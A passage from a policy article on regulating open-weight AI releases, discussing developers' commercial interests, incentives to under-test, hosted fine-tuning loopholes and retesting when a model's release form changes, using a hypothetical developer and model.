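Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks a much greater threat. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models. MacCarthy attributes the White House exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models, and the Little Tech Association. Regulators would do better to rely on test results that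 neither side produced.

If test results decide the form of release, a developer that wants to publish its model has a reason not to test too thoroughly. An evaluation that uses little computing power or poor tools may find no danger in a dangerous model. Paskov and colleagues found gaps in developers' evaluations, so most developers would have had few unwelcome results to act on. Setting the thresholds in advance would help, as would an outside tester who could repeat the most important tests with more effort.

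Requiring stricter tests only for "open-weight models" would also encourage developers to offer almost as much freedom to modify a model under another name. Alder could keep Wren's weights on its own servers and let customers fine-tune them with few restrictions. If Alder did not monitor those customers, they could make Wren nearly as dangerous as a downloaded copy, and Alder would not have to run the stricter tests.

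The last gap arises when a developer hosts a model first and publishes its weights later. Under a rule that tested each model only once, Alder could release Wren as a closed model in March, pass the lighter tests, and publish the weights in April. Tse and colleagues would close this gap by having developers retest a model when its form of release changes. If Alder already expected to publish the weights, it could run the worst-case tests in March to avoid testing twice in quick succession.

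If Alder waited a year, it would have a year of records showing how people had tried to misuse Wren, and other open models might have caught up, so the marginal risk could be much lower. But attackers' tools would also have improved, and a worst-case test from the previous year could underestimate what attackers could do with the weights. Alder should therefore compare Wren with the models and tools available on the day it publishes, and repeat the comparison if publication slips by several months.
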